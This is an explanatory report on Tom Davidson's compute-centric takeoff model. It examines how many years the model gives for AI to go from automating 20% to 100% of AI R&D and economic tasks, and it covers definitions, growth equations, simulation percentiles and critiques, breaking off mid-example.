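# Years from 20% to 100% automation of AI R&D in Davidson's takeoff model

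## What the 20% to 100% interval measures

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing some of people's mental work to being able to do all of it. A shorter takeoff leaves people less time to react. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses simulations to estimate how many years pass between when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could automate 100%. Across 10,000 simulated runs, the median was 4.3 years for tasks in AI research and development (AI R&D) and 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy, counting only runs in which AI reaches 100% by 2100. This report calls these two periods the R&D interval and the economy interval.

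Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. He released a draft in January 2023, and the funder published the report on 27 June 2023. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for the simulation, which Davidson calls the Full Takeoff Model. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, "takeoff" means the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson uses the word for an earlier interval, which ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. He chose this interval because he thinks more of the disagreement about takeoff depends on it.

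### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes all office work and much of a plumber's work, such as looking at the leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench. He means the smallest tasks a job can be broken into, so that he doesn't have to account for AI that can do half a task.

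AI can *readily perform* a task if organisations could profitably make the engineering and workflow changes it requires, and could make them within a year if they treated them as a priority. An AI system that could keep a firm's books only after three years of work on the firm's records doesn't meet this definition. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It could be one system or many narrow systems working together, and Davidson thinks the model fits the second case better.

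To *readily automate* a task, AI must also be available in sufficient quantity. Suppose people write a billion emails a day, a figure Davidson uses in the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, and AI can write them just as well, but the world has only enough computing power for AI to write 100 million. AI can then readily perform the task but not readily automate it. One running copy is enough for AGI to exist, while the 100% mark requires enough copies to replace everyone. The choice of definition usually shifts the simulation results by less than a year because, on Davidson's assumptions, training AGI takes so much computation that a world able to train it can already run a great many copies.

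The model also uses amounts of computation to get from percentages to dates. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The largest AI training run as of July 2022 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs means 10,000 times as much.

Davidson measures training runs in *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, with 2020 algorithms set at one. Raw FLOP would understate progress, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from less computation. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms (his illustration), a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶. Each percentage of tasks in the model corresponds to an amount of effective compute in the largest training run so far,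 and the effective FLOP gap is the distance between the amounts for 20% and 100%.

### How the tasks add up to a percentage

"20% of tasks" is not a count. Davidson weights each task in the economy by the money people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = pay earned while doing that task ÷ pay earned while doing all tasks

Each person's time on a task is weighted by their hourly pay, so an hour a surgeon spends on diagnosis counts for more than an hour a clerk spends on filing.

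For AI R&D, the weight is the task's share of research output instead. In practice, its share of pay can be used here too, because the two shares are equal at the model's starting point. For example, a hypothetical team might have four engineers who earn $100 an hour and a lead researcher who earns $200 an hour, all working 40 hours a week.

| Task | Engineers' hours | Lead's hours | Weekly pay | Weight |
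|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 60 | 0 | $6,000 | 25% |
| Fixing bugs and minding experiments | 60 | 0 | $6,000 | 25% |
| Analysing results | 40 | 10 | $6,000 | 25% |
| Choosing the next experiments | 0 | 30 | $6,000 | 25% |

Choosing experiments takes 15% of the team's hours and accounts for 25% of the weight. If AI could readily automate writing code and nothing else, the team would be at 25% automation.

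A team that spends a quarter of its working hours on coding would be at 25% if AI could write all of its code. This is why the percentage is so different from the share of code written by AI, which AI companies like to report. The code share can also overstate progress within coding. If AI can write 80% of the lines, but these are the easy ones and take up half of the coding hours, the team is at 12.5%. The code share could also understate what AI can do, because it measures use and a lab may be slow to adopt a capable system.

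In the model, people whose tasks AI has automated move at once to the remaining tasks, so 25% automation does not mean that a quarter of the researchers have nothing to do. Discussing the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson said he expects AI to take over parts of jobs within AI R&D, as Copilot does when it suggests code to programmers. He does not expect it to take over any one research job completely while the others remain.

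### What counts as AI R&D

Also unlike the code share, AI R&D in this model covers much more than the work of an AI lab. It includes software R&D, which develops better algorithms, and hardware R&D, which develops chips that deliver more FLOP per dollar. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each part its own production function, a formula that turns labour, computing power and equipment into research progress. A third production function covers ordinary goods and services. A single R&D percentage covers both software and hardware, so an AI system that could do everything an algorithms researcher does but little of what a chip designer does would still be well short of 100%.

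The percentage covers only cognitive tasks, so even at 100% AI would not have replaced every input to R&D. Chip research also needs machines and tests of materials. Davidson's best guess is that this equipment accounts for 30% of the inputs, a share that stays fixed however good AI becomes, so "100% automated" refers to the other 70%. Hands-on human work in a chip laboratory doesn't fit neatly into this division, and he suggests counting it with the equipment. In software research, the equivalent of equipment is computing power for experiments, so a lab at 100% could have unlimited AI researchers waiting for the same chips to test their ideas.

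### Why the clock starts at 20%

Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, without much else having changed. He thought 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. The 20% threshold also has a rough economic meaning. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to workers, so AI that could do 20% of their work could add around $10 trillion a year. He notes that this estimate is a bit high because many tasks have a physical component, but that AI would probably also produce more than the people it replaced, which would raise the estimate.

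These reasons concern the economy and apply only loosely to AI R&D, since self-driving cars, for example, contribute nothing to chip design. A better defence for starting the R&D interval at 20% comes from Davidson's algebra for a simplified version of the model in the *Takeoff speeds report*. In that version, AI begins to contribute more to the growth of research input than hiring and spending do when it has automated about 25% of R&D tasks, or somewhat more once he allows for bottlenecks. The interval therefore starts shortly before AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, which seems sensible. But nothing special happens at exactly 20%, and a different starting point would give a different number of years.

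### What AI could do and what people use it for

The percentages measure how much work AI could automate, whether or not it has actually done so. AI might reach 100% while people still held all their jobs, provided that it was good enough, and there was enough of it, to replace them. Davidson calls a takeoff measured this way *capabilities takeoff* and separates it from *impact takeoff*, the speed at which AI changes the world in practice.

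Davidson considered measuring impact instead, for instance by the years between 5% and 20% annual growth in world output. Growth figures are easy to look up, but regulation or a shortage of machines could hold growth down while AI advanced quickly, and the economic signs might appear only after AI had become dangerous. He expects impact to lag behind capability in the economy as a whole, though AI well above human level might remove the obstacles. He expects shorter delays inside AI R&D, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. If he is right, the R&D interval is more realistic than the one for the whole economy, and it should be fairly close to the time that labs and chip firms would actually take to go from 20% to 100% automation.

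Davidson's percentage includes tasks that AI could do but that nobody has yet given it, so evidence about use bears on the interval only indirectly. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) use a repeated national survey of the US labour market to find out what work the technology does. A survey of that kind does not capture tasks that AI could do but is not yet used for.

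### Can anyone measure it?

The most obvious objection to the percentage is that nobody can observe it. Davidson largely agrees, writing that his quantities are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today", and that there is some risk they are made-up concepts from a growth model with no grounding in reality. He defends them by arguing that they should have meaningful counterparts in the world, and that economic growth, the measurable alternative, can diverge from what AI is able to do.

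Davidson also offers a rough check based on revenue. Automating 1% of the world's cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of those tasks. High revenue would be good evidence of capability, but low revenue may only reflect slow adoption, which the definition is meant to set aside. The check is weaker still for the R&D interval, because a lab that uses its own AI for its own research earns no revenue from that use.

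*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) shows that someone could make a defensible direct estimate of the percentage, though with wide error bars. It used three AI models to classify 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities across 923 US occupations, and found that 40.2% of labour time, weighted by economic importance, went to tasks within AI's current cognitive reach. This figure is not on Davidson's scale, because the paper scores the difficulty of deployment and legal restrictions separately, whereas Davidson's "readily" includes the cost and time of adoption. The scores are also AI models' judgments about task descriptions, not results from trials of AI doing the work.

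So Davidson's reply justifies using the percentage in a model, but gives less support for using it as a milestone to watch for. Two careful observers could easily disagree by two years about when AI R&D reached 20% automation, which is nearly half the median interval of 4.3 years.

Cost is a smaller concern, although an AI system that can do a task only at a thousand dollars an hour has not automated much. Davidson estimated that renting enough computing power to match a human brain already cost about $10 an hour, and he expected prices to fall. He therefore assumed that AI would be cheaper than people almost as soon as it could do the work. He allows that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

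### New tasks

The list of tasks is fixed, even though the work people do changes over time. If researchers spend half their time by 2030 checking what AI agents have done, that task will still get almost no weight, because the weights are from 2020, when hardly anyone was paid to do it.

Davidson answers that the tasks in the model stay the same while their importance changes. When AI automates a task, its output becomes plentiful and less valuable, so the tasks people still do make up more of the total value, much as health care and education have grown as a share of the economy while farming has shrunk. He treats a new task as a new application of some old task that AI cannot yet do. For example, checking an agent's work would be a new use of the judgment that researchers already applied to each other's work.

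I think this is a good answer for the two ends of the interval and a poor one for the middle.

At 100%, AI can do all of the tasks that made up AI R&D in 2020, and therefore any new task that combines them. At 20%, the mix of work has probably not changed much since 2020. Between these points, the percentage is hard to interpret, because AI that could automate 60% of research tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, might cover only 30% of what researchers are doing by then. Updating the weights each year would not help much, because tasks lose value once they are automated, so the percentage could fall while AI improved.

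In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer questioned the choice of year for the weights. Machine translation had become so cheap and reliable by 2020 that its weight may be artificially low, so the reviewer proposed rerunning the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to check the results. The reviewer also noted that before AI can do everything people do, it will probably do useful mental work that people never could, perhaps in research as well. Nobody has ever been paid for such work, so its weight is zero in any year, and AI could speed up research considerably through it without raising the percentage.

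## How the model turns computing growth into years

Davidson estimates the number of years by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The speed is how many OOMs the largest training run grows by each year. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, so at half an OOM a year, crossing it would take eight years. The speed is harder to work out because it changes as investment rises and AI takes over more of the research.

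### How wide the gap is

Nobody has trained AGI, so the evidence about the gap is indirect, and Davidson thinks anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs is plausible. His median guess for the AGI training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He adapted this from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimated training requirements by comparing AI with brains and evolution. The largest training run in 2022 was about 11.5 OOMs short of that figure. Davidson also doubted that a run 300 times as large would reach 20% of tasks, which reduces the maximum gap to about 9 OOMs.

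One way to guess the gap is to look at how much AI improved with past increases in computation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to 100%, which implies a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude.

Evidence from human brains points to a smaller gap. The studies Davidson reviewed in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times as large would also need about ten times as much data, so it would take 100 times as much computation to train, a gap of 2 OOMs. This is a very long extrapolation, since the standard deviation of brain size in these studies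 is only about 10%. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, while computers can be far better than people at one task, such as multiplying seven-digit numbers, and useless at another.

Horizon length could make the gap larger. Horizon length is roughly how long an AI system must work on a training example before anyone can tell whether it did well. If ten-second examples are enough to teach AI 20% of tasks but the rest require month-long examples, each month-long example takes about 5 orders of magnitude more computation than a ten-second one.

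The gap between 20% and 100% automation could be small if firms find it hard to automate only part of a job. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks. Each job needs 90 of them, and a firm can't use AI in a job until AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it becomes useful in most jobs at about the same time, shortly before it can do those jobs completely.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson also scores each kind of evidence from 1 to 5 for how much weight he gives it:

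| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between domains, such as language benchmarks | about 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | smaller, no figure | 4 |

The best guess of 4 OOMs is a compromise between these. Davidson would lower it to 2 to 3 OOMs if training AGI required only 10³⁰ FLOP, and raise it to 5 to 6 if it required 10³⁸ or more. None of this evidence is strong, and with computing growing by half an OOM a year, an error of 2 OOMs changes the answer by four years.

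### How fast the largest training run grows

Three quantities determine the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

"Software" here means the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)

These are continuous growth rates, so dividing the total by 2.3 converts it to OOMs per year. For example, a total of 92% per year is 0.4 OOMs per year.

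Spending on the largest run can rise because the world makes more chips or that run uses a larger share of them. Davidson thinks the practical limit for one run is about 10% of the world's computation in a year, which could mean using 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the largest run was 3 to 4 OOMs below this limit. He expected the gap to shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030, because spending on training was growing faster than the supply of chips.

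Davidson's simple case leaves out any help from AI and has a gap of 4 OOMs. The larger share of chips provides one of them. Better software, better chips and more chips provide the other three at about 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes 7.5 years, or roughly 8. The larger share adds no time because its growth happens in parallel. Total growth starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to 0.4 once the share reaches its limit.

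If the gap were only 2 OOMs, the same calculation would give two to three years. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if AI did no research. For instance, one company might buy most of Nvidia's chips for a year and do a training run 100 times as large as any before it. If training runs have already grown close to the limit by the time AI reaches 20% automation, there is less room for such a jump.

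### What changes at wake-up

Davidson assumes that investors recognize AI's potential once it could readily automate about 6% of tasks in the economy. After that, annual growth in spending rises from about 4% to 17% for chip research and from 20% to 25% for software research. World spending on chips grows by 22% a year, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run roughly doubles each year until it reaches its limit.

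These rates come from loose historical comparisons. US defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, for example, and munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the resulting numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The model also doesn't represent why firms invest. Its firms don't compare the cost of a training run with the profit they expect from it, and their spending follows the assumed rates. Davidson called this "a significant weakness of the report" when a reader raised it. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, also links computing power and better algorithms to the set of tasks AI can perform. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed it, thought it was better than earlier models, including Davidson's, at representing how money earned from automation pays for new chip factories.

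### How research becomes progress

To turn research spending into better chips and algorithms, Davidson uses a standard model from growth economics. Each time the total research ever done in a field doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of cumulative research

For chips, FLOP per dollar grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2022 while cumulative research spending grew by 5.4%, so *r* is about 5.2. For software, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms grew by 52% a year while research spending grew by about 20%, so *r* is about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25, partly because researchers can quickly test ideas on image recognition but can't yet test how much an idea reduces the cost of training AGI. The halving is a judgment call, and using 2.5 would make takeoff faster.

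Progress gets harder even if *r* stays constant, because each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. For software, where *r* is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much research as the previous one, compared with about 1.14 times for chips, where *r* is 5.2. Davidson also assumes that *r* falls towards zero as software and chips approach their physical limits.

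Using cumulative research also delays the effect of wake-up. If annual spending on chip research starts to grow by 17% a year instead of 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach growth of 10% a year. Davidson suspects this makes his forecast too slow, since a rush of investment might begin with a one-off jump in spending.

The model also includes a penalty for parallel work, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Effective research is the amount of research raised to a power below one. Davidson's best guess for the power is about two-thirds, so twice as many researchers produce about 1.6 times as much effective research. The penalty doesn't change the long-run forecast, because he estimates *r* from the same history and a larger penalty implies a higher *r*, but it makes progress respond more slowly to a sudden increase in research.

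### How partial automation speeds up research

Suppose AI automates a fraction *f* of research tasks. Once the people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human work as before. If AI does as much work on each automated task, total research input rises by the same factor.

AI will probably do much more than that, because many more copies of it can work on each task. How much the extra work helps depends on whether one kind of research can make up for a shortage of another. The model's production functions are of a type that economists call CES. In simplified form, with equally important tasks, the one for research is:

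research input = [average over all tasks of (work on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the tasks with the least work hold back the total. With unlimited AI work, the automated tasks add nothing to the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. Only the human work on the other tasks remains, so research input rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

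| Tasks automated | Minimum, 1/(1 − f) | Maximum at ρ = −0.5 | Maximum if ρ were −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times |

The choice of ρ matters little at 20% automation but a lot at 75%. Davidson bases his value on evidence he considers only weakly relevant, so the model's account of late takeoff is much less certain than its account of the start. He expects the actual increase to be well above the minimum because he assumes that the world uses a large share of its computing power to run AI researchers after wake-up.

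The increase from AI multiplies the increase from hiring, so if people and equipment double the research input and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large. Progress rises by less than that because of the penalty for parallel work, diminishing returns, and the need for laboratory equipment and experiments. Davidson's rough guess is that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would make chip research about 100 times faster.

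### The training requirement for each percentage of tasks

The simulation also needs to know how many tasks AI can perform after a training run of any given size. The AGI training requirement gives the point for 100%, and subtracting the effective FLOP gap gives the point for 20%. The code derives a few other points from the same two numbers and interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale. With Davidson's best guesses, the points are:

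| Tasks AI can perform | Effective compute needed | OOMs below AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 5.4 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ FLOP | 4.9 |
| 20% | 10³² FLOP | 4.0 |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ FLOP | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10³⁶ FLOP | 0 |

Each further order of magnitude generally adds more tasks than the last. Davidson expected this because early increases in training had apparently let AI do very few economically useful tasks.

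Partly for convenience, the model always sets the distance from about 1% to 20% of tasks at half the distance from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess is that the two distances are about equal or that the first is larger, but equal distances would have ruled out some combinations of AGI requirements and gap size that he wanted to allow. For instance, if AGI required 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap from 20% to 100% were 4 OOMs, equal distances would mean that AI reached 1% of tasks at 10²² FLOP. The largest training run in 2022 was hundreds of times larger than that, yet AI's revenue suggested that it could not do even 1% of tasks.

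In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the largest training run determines one level of automation for goods and services and another for AI R&D. Davidson sets the training requirements for R&D tasks slightly lower than those for the economy. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the report's main lessons, he guesses that AI able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would also automate 20% to 40% of those in AI R&D, which would make research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

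### The feedback loop

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and uses the curves to find which tasks AI can perform. It then checks whether there is enough computing power to run AI on those tasks. The combined work of AI and people determines how much software and chips improve, and these improvements make the next training run larger. AI can then do more tasks and contribute more research. Better software and chips also let more copies of AI work on each task it has already automated.

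Software improvements take effect immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design has no effect until factories produce it. If automation also raises economic growth from 3% a year to 7%, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster.

Once AI does all the research, software progress can accelerate even if the world makes no more chips. This happens if *r* for software is above 1, before allowing for the penalty for parallel work. Doubling cumulative research then more than doubles the AI research the same chips can support, so the next doubling takes less time. Davidson's estimate of 1.25 is only slightly above this threshold, and he expects *r* to fall as software improves.

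The simple case gave about 8 years for the economy interval. The full model without AI automation gives about 12, because it includes delays that the simple case left out, such as the slow response of cumulative research to new spending. Adding the automation loop reduces this to about 5 years, making the crossing about 2.5 times as fast.

A set of comparison runs in the *Takeoff speeds report* has a slightly different starting figure of 14.0 years without automation, which falls to 5.0 with it. In the same runs, automation shortens the interval from 0.9 years to 0.4 under Davidson's most aggressive assumptions, and from 46.5 years to 27.0 under his most conservative ones. The automation loop matters a great deal, but the other assumptions matter more, because changing them moves the result between 0.4 and 27.0 years even with automation included.

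### Does the model describe the real world?

The simulation shows what follows from Davidson's assumptions. He argues in detail for the value of each input, but an important objection is that he says much less about why the inputs should interact in the real world as they do in the code. Without reasons to believe that they do, a result such as "about five years" describes only how the model behaves.

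Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much training as Davidson assumes, but agrees with him about the first 20%. They would raise the AGI training requirement to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap to 7 OOMs, which leaves the requirement for 20% at 10³². In the simulation, wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, because the wider gap stretches the whole curve of training requirements and lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But thinking the hardest tasks need more training is no reason to think the easiest need less. With a curve that keeps the early points fixed, takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

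Davidson replies that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, we should expect tasks below 20% to be closer together too. This is a reason to expect the two parts of the curve to be somewhat related, but it doesn't justify the fixed ratio in the code.

The objection also applies to some of Davidson's general lessons. He says that, for a given AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because weaker AI has more time to help with research. This is true in the model if only the gap changes, but in reality, whatever makes takeoff slow may also make weaker AI less helpful. If the gap is 7 OOMs, ρ is −1.25 and extra computing power at run time can't make up for a smaller training run, the simulation gives a slower takeoff and later AGI.

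In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson also argues that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. His reasoning is that AI progress is already fast and will probably be faster after 20% automation, so if ten years were not enough, the gap between 20% and 100% would have to be huge. The speed of recent progress is good evidence that doesn't depend on the model, but progress may not stay that fast. A shortage of good training data could delay automation of the later tasks and discourage investors, even if AGI needed only a moderate amount of computation. The model provides no evidence against this possibility, because it includes neither data nor a fall in investment.

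Davidson acknowledges that he left data out of the model, and he lengthens his personal estimates by about 30% to allow for this and other sources of delay. That correction is reasonable if the model is roughly right and a few things slow progress down, but it doesn't help much if a different process determines the pace.

Davidson also suggests that sceptics can treat the percentage of tasks as an arbitrary scale on which AI improves. That may be enough to measure the distance to AGI, but the automation formula only works if *f* is a real share of the work. If 50% on the scale doesn't correspond to half of the research, there is no reason to expect AI to multiply research input by 2 to 8 at that point. The reduction from 12 years to 5 depends on such multipliers.

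## The estimates, and why AI R&D takes longer than the whole economy

Davidson gets an economy interval of about 5 years when he uses his best guess for every input. He is very unsure about many of those inputs, so his main estimates come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly chosen inputs to show the spread of results. Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times, and *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can try other inputs.

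### Choosing the inputs

Davidson explains the sampling in the long summary on Open Philanthropy's website. For each input he chose a best guess, an "aggressive" value that makes takeoff faster and a "conservative" value that makes it slower. Each random draw is equally likely to land on either side of the best guess and never goes beyond the aggressive or conservative value. Within each side the draws are log-uniform. If the best guess were 4 and the aggressive value 16, a draw on that side would be as likely to land between 4 and 8 as between 8 and 16, because each range is a doubling.

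The exception is the AGI training requirement, whose draws Davidson adapts from Cotra's biological anchors report. He adds one order of magnitude because Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which Davidson considers a lower bar than AGI. He also gives a 4% probability, down from Cotra's 10%, that training would take more computation than evolution did.

Davidson gives the growth rates of different kinds of AI spending a strong correlation, because drawing every input independently would produce implausible scenarios, such as one in which spending on chip research soars while spending on software research barely grows. He gives the AGI training requirement a medium correlation with the effective FLOP gap, because whatever raises the requirement, such as a need for month-long training examples, may not apply to the easiest 20% of tasks. A low training requirement also tends to go with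 fast growth in spending, because spending would start from a lower base. He suspects these correlations are too strong, which would make extreme results too common, but the hard limits on each input make extreme results rarer.

Some draws still contradict what people knew about AI in 2022, because a low AGI training requirement and a wide gap together imply that AI could already do many tasks by then. The procedure rejects any draw that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI R&D. It then redraws every input except the AGI training requirement. Davidson doesn't redraw that requirement because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution to reflect that AGI did not seem close, and he didn't want to count the same evidence twice.

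This rule makes takeoff faster. When a low training requirement is incompatible with a wide gap, the rule keeps the requirement and narrows the gap, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

The intervals also leave out the about 11% of runs in which AI can't automate 100% of tasks by 2100. In most of these, AGI is very hard to build, which tends to go with a slow takeoff, so the published intervals are probably somewhat shorter than they would be if they included every run.

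### The two intervals

| Percentile | R&D interval (years) | Economy interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 90th | 14.6 | 12.5 |

In a tenth of the runs, AI went from automating 20% of R&D tasks to automating 100% in 1.6 years or less. In another tenth, this took 14.6 years or more, at least nine times as long. The long runs raise the averages well above the medians, to 6.5 years for R&D and 5.1 for the economy.

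The intervals differ most, in relative terms, at the fast end. Slightly more than 1% of runs have an R&D interval of less than a year, while between 10% and 20% have an economy interval that short.

The R&D interval is also longer than the other measures of takeoff in the same simulation. The median is 2.4 years for growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20% a year, and 2.1 years for AI to go from doubling humanity's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten.

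Some published figures for the economy differ from these. The long summary gives a 90th percentile of about 11 years in its text and 12.5 in its table. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, with AGI arriving in 2045 instead of 2043. The most likely explanation is that the numbers come from different versions of the inputs. The 0.7-year difference in medians is small next to the overall spread, but comparing the 4.3 years for R&D with 3.6 for the economy would halve the apparent difference between the two intervals.

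### When the milestones fall

The same simulation gives a date for each milestone, in decimal years:

| Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 2026.6 | 2036.6 | 2083.1 |
| 20% of AI R&D | 2026.8 | 2036.7 | 2082.2 |
| 20% of the economy | 2027.7 | 2038.3 | 2088.2 |
| 100% of AI R&D | 2029.4 | 2042.9 | 2100 or later |
| 100% of the economy | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |

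Davidson's median dates now look late compared with newer forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts near-complete automation about eleven years earlier than Davidson's median. The two forecasts don't cover exactly the same thing, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models progress in software, while Davidson's milestone also includes chip design.

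The intervals can't be calculated by subtracting the median dates in this table. Subtracting the median date for 20% of R&D from the median date for 100% gives 6.2 years, not 4.3, and the same subtraction for the economy gives 5.0 instead of 2.9. The results differ because the run with the median starting date is generally not the run with the median finishing date, and because the dates include runs that miss the 2100 deadline, which the intervals leave out.

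Subtracting one median interval from the other has a similar problem. The medians of 4.3 and 2.9 years differ by 1.4, but R&D doesn't necessarily take 1.4 years longer in a typical run. Suppose there were only three runs, with R&D intervals of 2, 5 and 9 years and economy intervals of 1, 2 and 8.5 years. The medians, 5 and 2, differ by 3 years, but the differences within each run are 1, 3 and 0.5 years, which have a median of 1.

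Averages are safer to subtract, because the difference between two averages over the same runs equals the average difference. AI R&D takes an average of 6.5 years and the whole economy 5.1, a difference of 1.4 years, though a few very long takeoffs could account for much of that.

### Davidson's own estimates

Davidson doesn't take the simulation's results as his final view. After adjusting them by eye for things the model leaves out, he arrives at these estimates:

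| Percentile | R&D interval (years) | Economy interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 5 | 3 |
| 90th | 25 | 20 |

Davidson adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that crosses even a wide gap. This raises the probability for the R&D interval from barely more than 1% to about 10%.

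In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson puts the chance of a substantial jump around human level at roughly 6%, meaning that more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate arrives all at once. He starts from a study by the research group AI Impacts, which found large jumps in 20 of 38 technological trends. That is about half, but the group had gone looking for jumps, so he divides by four. He divides by four again because progress in AI has been fairly smooth, AGI covers a broad range of abilities, and a jump needn't happen just before AGI. This leaves 3%, which he doubles because of an argument by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares about how different humans are from chimpanzees. The divisors are guesses, so the result is useful only as a sign that he considers a jump unlikely but worth including.

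Davidson's general 30% allowance for delays covers the missing data and the time research organisations may need to start using AI and move people onto new tasks. The extra chance of a very fast takeoff partly offsets the allowance, so his median for R&D rises only from 4.3 years to 5.

Davidson's 90th percentile of 25 years is harder to explain, because adding 30% to the simulation's 14.6 years gives only 19. He states the 2100 condition only for the simulation's results, so his own estimates may include worlds in which AGI arrives after 2100. He also describes his probabilities as "still massively in flux", so differences of this size may not mean much. None of his estimates allow for companies or governments deliberately slowing down, for example by delaying deployment for more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

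### Why the R&D interval is longer

Davidson thinks AI R&D is probably easier to automate than the economy as a whole, and the median dates for 20% and 100% automation are both earlier for AI R&D. Yet AI R&D takes longer to get from 20% to 100%, which seems odd for the easier field.

Davidson explains in a footnote why the R&D interval is longer. If R&D is much easier to automate, then by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it can already do most R&D tasks, and AI progress has sped up a great deal. The R&D interval starts earlier, while people still do most of the research, so it includes some slow years before the economy interval begins. Davidson makes the same point in his forum post on the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where he puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50% for the economy and 30% for R&D.

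The relationship between the two intervals is a matter of simple arithmetic. An interval is its end date minus its start date, so:

R&D interval − economy interval = R&D's lead at 20% − R&D's lead at 100%

AI R&D takes longer than the whole economy to go from 20% to 100% automation because its lead shrinks along the way. In the simulation, AI R&D reaches 20% automation an average of 1.9 years before the whole economy, but reaches 100% an average of only 0.3 years before it. The difference of 1.6 years agrees with the 1.4 years calculated from the average intervals, allowing for rounding.

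An invented example shows why a lead would shrink. Suppose the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs for both R&D and the economy, but R&D needs one OOM less at each milestone. Progress is accelerating, so successive OOMs take 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years. R&D crosses the first four:

2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5 years

The economy reaches 20% one OOM later and crosses the last four:

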